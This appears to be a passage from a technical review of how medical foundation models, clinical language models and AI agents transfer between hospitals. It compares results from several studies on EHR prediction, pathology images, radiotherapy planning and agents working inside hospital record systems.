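Other health-record models did worse without retraining. *PULSE-ICU* (2025) describes an intensive-care model from Boston with an average AUROC of about 0.65 on three outside datasets. Fine-tuning on local data raised that average by 0.20 to 0.25. *Foundation models for electronic health records* (Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues, 2025) moved a network from Boston to the University of Chicago. The network predicted intensive-care admission and ventilation poorly at first, but fine-tuning on just 5% of the local data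 helped.

*Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) reports the same order for models that recommend treatments. Training from scratch at the target hospital worked best, followed by fine-tuning and then the unchanged model. Even the unchanged model improved on the clinicians' decisions by the study's own measure, so some of what it had learned was useful at the target hospital.

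### Record models with a locally trained head

The most favourable results come from Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*. They took a public network pretrained on 2.57 million Stanford patients to two hospitals, the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and Beth Israel in Boston. The eight tasks included death in hospital, readmission and dangerously abnormal blood results. These are the average AUROCs:

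| Model | Toronto | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees, trained locally | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford network, frozen, with local heads | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford network after further pretraining on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |
| Same design, pretrained only on local records | About 0.90 | About 0.85 |

The frozen network's lead over the decision trees could be due to chance at both hospitals (p = 0.18 and 0.23). In Toronto, about two-thirds of the lead comes from one task, predicting severely low sodium. Only 92 of the 37,960 patients had that outcome, and about 14 of them would have been in the test set.

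At both hospitals, the local trees were better at predicting a stay of a week or more (0.866 against 0.815 in Toronto, and 0.831 against 0.792 in Boston). Length of stay depends heavily on how a hospital discharges its patients, so it isn't surprising that local training helped most on this task.

Guo and colleagues also reduced the number of labelled examples. After further pretraining, the Stanford network needed only 128 per task, half of them patients with the outcome where enough existed, to match trees trained on all the local data. This is a real saving in labels, but the hospital needs much more than 128 patients:

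- Further pretraining used unlabelled local records. To match a fully local network, it took 10% of Toronto's and 40% of Boston's, or roughly 100,000 to 160,000 patients at each.
- The team kept the full labelled validation set for choosing the heads' settings, on the assumption that hospitals would have one.
- At Toronto's rate of severely low sodium, finding 64 cases would take about 26,000 admissions.

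The network also has a fixed vocabulary of 65,536 codes and drops all others. It processed 51% fewer events in Toronto, and 31% fewer in Boston, than the locally pretrained network did, even though both hospitals' data were already in OMOP form. It still performed well, which suggests that much of a record is redundant for these tasks.

Jeanselme and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion at Columbia University's hospital in New York. They froze a different network pretrained at Stanford and trained heads on 100 to 100,000 Columbia examples. Across 14 tasks, the Stanford network consistently did worse than the same design pretrained at Columbia, and worse than the best conventional model trained there.

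Differences in the strength of the local models probably explain part of the disagreement. Columbia's own network was trained on about 4 million patients, far more than Toronto or Boston had. The Toronto results support this explanation, since a local network trained there significantly outperformed the frozen Stanford one once the local network had 80% of the hospital's records.

The tasks also differed, since most of those at Columbia involved predicting new diagnoses within a year, while those at Toronto and Boston concerned the current hospital stay or the month after it. Recording habits may matter too, since the average Columbia patient had entries on 118 days a year, compared with 29 in a public sample of Stanford patients. Jeanselme and colleagues moved only one network to one hospital, so they could not separate these explanations.

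The two studies' calibration results also differ, so a hospital can't assume that a pretrained network will give accurate probabilities. In Toronto and Boston, the frozen network's probabilities were more accurate than those of the local trees. At Columbia, when labels were scarce, even locally pretrained networks had average calibration errors of 7 to 8 percentage points, compared with 4 for the best conventional model.

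At the three US health systems where Burkhart and colleagues tested federated learning, pretrained networks transferred between systems averaged 0.785, while decision trees trained at the target system averaged 0.793. A hospital with plenty of data would therefore have done about as well with an ordinary local model.

*Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026) transfers even less of the model. Its agents learned which network designs worked on 125,819 patients at four Florida sites, then used this to design networks for a fifth site and for Boston, without transferring any weights. The method saves design work but not data, since the new network in Boston still needed 42,494 local patients for pretraining and 3,642 others for fine-tuning.

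### Hospital signatures in image models

Image foundation models can process images from almost any hospital, but the vector R often contains enough information to identify the hospital, as the 2025 comparison of ten pathology models showed.

That comparison also found an effect on diagnosis. When classifiers built on these models got the type of cancer wrong, the errors came from confusion with images of other cancers from the same centre.

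A small invented example shows how this happens. Let R have two numbers, the first for tissue type and the second for the colour of the stain. A new lung tumour from hospital A is at (1, 0). The classifier has two reference images:

| Reference image | R | Distance from the new image |
|---|---|---|
| Lung tumour, hospital B | (1, 3) | 3 |
| Bowel tumour, hospital A | (3, 0) | 2 |

A classifier that picks the closest reference would label the new image a bowel tumour, because the difference in staining outweighs the correct information about tissue type.

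A head trained on labelled images from several hospitals could learn to give the stain less weight. The liver MRI study also showed that a visible signature doesn't always harm the prediction. The pathology comparison did not test an unchanged model against one trained at a new hospital, so it does not measure how much accuracy a hospital would lose.

### Language models that predict from text

Gao and colleagues also gave patient histories as text to MedGemma, a 27-billion-parameter medical language model, without training it on NYU patients. This comes close to the full test, because the records are private and the comparison included models trained at NYU. MedGemma's average AUROC at two years was 0.659, about 0.11 below the network fine-tuned for each disease.

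MedGemma scored slightly higher than that network for pancreatic cancer (0.620 against 0.607) but far lower for prostate cancer (0.659 against 0.905), which was the largest gap. The prostate result is odd, since a patient's sex alone separates many of those who will get the disease from those who won't. MedGemma's knowledge of the disease evidently did not produce a usable ranking of patients. The model is also much smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so a newer one might do considerably better. The format of the text can matter too, and *MedJev* lists its use of a single prompt and format per task as a limitation.

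General medical knowledge doesn't include a hospital's habits. Ding, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology*, name local practice patterns as one reason why general models underperform in their field, along with specialised vocabulary. They describe a project that fine-tuned LLaMA-2, a small open model from 2023, on as many as 7,903 cases from institutional records:

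| Task and measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Type of radiation, accuracy | 0.499 | 0.705 |
| Diagnosis code, accuracy | 0.180 | 0.642 |
| Treatment regimen, word overlap with the clinicians' answer | 0.075 | 0.531 |

These gains reflect both medical knowledge and local custom. The model's answers were scored against what the institution's clinicians had chosen and written, and Ding and colleagues note that several regimens may be reasonable for the same diagnosis. Copying the local phrasing also raises word-overlap scores. The fine-tuned model could therefore lose some of its advantage at another hospital, just as a conventional site-specific model would.

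### Radiotherapy planning from written instructions

A clinic can more easily adapt a model to its own practices when the model accepts instructions. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to plan treatment for 20 patients with head and neck cancer at one institution, without training it on any earlier plans.

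The agent operated Eclipse, a commercial planning program, much as a human planner does. It set dose limits for each organ, let the program calculate a plan, compared the doses with the doctor's goals and then adjusted the limits. A separate tool did the arithmetic. In an example case, the process took less than five minutes.

The team compared the results with the plans that staff had made for the same patients. They also ran the agent without its guidance on how the program's settings behave. The figures are averages:

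| Measure | Clinical plans | Agent with guidance | Agent without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest dose anywhere | 76.2 Gy | 74.5 Gy | 74.2 Gy |
| Volume at full dose divided by target volume | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Highest dose to the spinal cord and a 5 mm margin | 44.9 Gy | 44.5 Gy | 48.9 Gy |
| Highest dose to the brainstem | 22.1 Gy | 24.6 Gy | 27.6 Gy |
| Median dose to the left parotid (a salivary gland) | 22.7 Gy | 19.2 Gy | 23.2 Gy |
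| Median dose to the pharynx | 47.5 Gy | 39.9 Gy | 49.2 Gy |

With guidance, the agent's plans were about as good as the clinical ones, and better on several measures. The high-dose region fitted the target more closely and the salivary glands received less radiation, although the brainstem received slightly more.

Without guidance, the average dose around the spinal cord was well above 45 Gy, the limit in the example case. Eclipse penalises the square of any excess dose, so planners usually have to request a lower dose than they want. The agent lacked this information until the team added it to the prompt.

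The agent also needed the doctor's dose goals for each patient, and instructions to treat some goals as reference points instead of strict targets. Yang and colleagues say other institutions would need their own instructions, because guidelines and doctors' preferences differ.

GPT-4.1 was unchanged, but the team wrote and tested the instructions at the same institution. They compared the agent with human planners, not with a locally trained model, and they judged the plans by dose figures without treating anyone. The obvious next step would be to test the agent at a second hospital. The prostate network described earlier needed 20 plans from a second institution to learn that institution's style. If a page of instructions could convey the style instead, adaptation would take much less work.

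### Agents that build a separate model at each hospital

An AI agent can build a new model for each hospital from whatever that hospital records, rather than making one model fit every hospital. *FedEHR-Agents* (Bai, Wang and Li, 2026) gave each of three hospitals in the eICU database an agent based on GPT-5 mini. Each agent writes code to clean the records, chooses and constructs the inputs, trains a model, and revises its own instructions based on the results.

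The agents also learn from each other. After each round, every hospital sends its revised instructions to a server, along with a summary of what worked, such as which inputs mattered most. The server combines these into shared advice for the next round. Patient records and trained models stay at the hospital, although the summaries could reveal something about the patients.

After five rounds, the team measured the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly, the average PPV):

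| Outcome | Agents working alone | Agents sharing advice | One agent with all the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, 48-hour task | 0.218 | 0.236 | 0.242 |
| Respiratory failure, 4-hour task | 0.171 | 0.194 | 0.204 |
| Stay of more than 7 days | 0.483 | 0.532 | 0.578 |
| Sepsis | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.337 |

Sharing advice helped in all four tasks, and for mortality and respiratory failure it recovered most of the benefit of pooling the records. In the mortality task, removing the part of the agent that prepares the inputs lowered the score from 0.236 to 0.219, almost exactly the score of an agent working alone. This suggests that the choice and construction of inputs strongly affect the result.

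Each hospital in this study trains its own model on its own labelled patients, and every hospital tested took part in the sharing. The method therefore automates retraining but does not remove the need for it. That could still be valuable, since a local version seems to require staff time more than anything else.

The evaluation was easier than a real installation in one way. All the eICU hospitals' data are in the same set of tables, so the agents did not have to match different record systems' names for the same test.

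### Agents in an unfamiliar record system

An agent that works directly in a hospital's record system has to handle differences between hospitals that a prediction model does not have to handle. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) list examples in *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills*, including different network addresses for the same functions, customised drug lists and local operating rules. An agent trained on one hospital's system can produce badly formatted requests at another or fail partway through a task.

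In MedAgentBench, a simulated record system where agents look up information and place orders, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 69.67% of the tasks correctly. Many of its failures came from strict formatting rules. That model dates from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Smaller models that a hospital could run on its own computers did substantially worse.

The team's remedy does not change the model's weights. An agent first practises in a simulator while a second language model judges each step and writes a general rule, such as how to convert a date of birth into an age. When the agent later meets a similar situation, the software finds the most relevant rule and adds it to the prompt. With this memory, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters ran every task to the end, and its success rate rose by 22.67 percentage points.

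Yang and colleagues tested this in a single simulated system and left testing at several hospitals to future work. They expect each new hospital to build its own simulator, have experts write typical requests, and generate its own rules. This local preparation replaces retraining and may be cheaper, but it still needs people who know the hospital.

### Computing and testing at each hospital

Computing is less of an obstacle than these models' size suggests, at least for a large hospital. Jeanselme and colleagues pretrained each network on Columbia's records in 0.7 to 3 days, using a server with four high-end graphics processors. Training the heads took less than a day per network, compared with 11 days to prepare inputs and fit the conventional models. Guo and colleagues found that further pretraining was 58% to 70% faster than starting from scratch, but note that hospitals without the resources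 to do it would not benefit.

A hospital that uses a language model can either send patient information to an outside service, which raises privacy problems, or run the model itself, which limits the size of model it can use. *MedJev* kept all processing local. Using an outside service also makes the hospital depend on its supplier, and if the supplier replaces the model, the hospital has to repeat its tests.

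A shared record model should reduce the work needed for each additional task, because the hospital maps its records once and then trains only a small head for each outcome. It doesn't reduce the work of testing in the same way. In the Toronto and Boston experiments, 64 patients with the outcome were enough to train a head, but measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 such patients. A hospital that adopts such a model would therefore use most of its labelled cases to test it.
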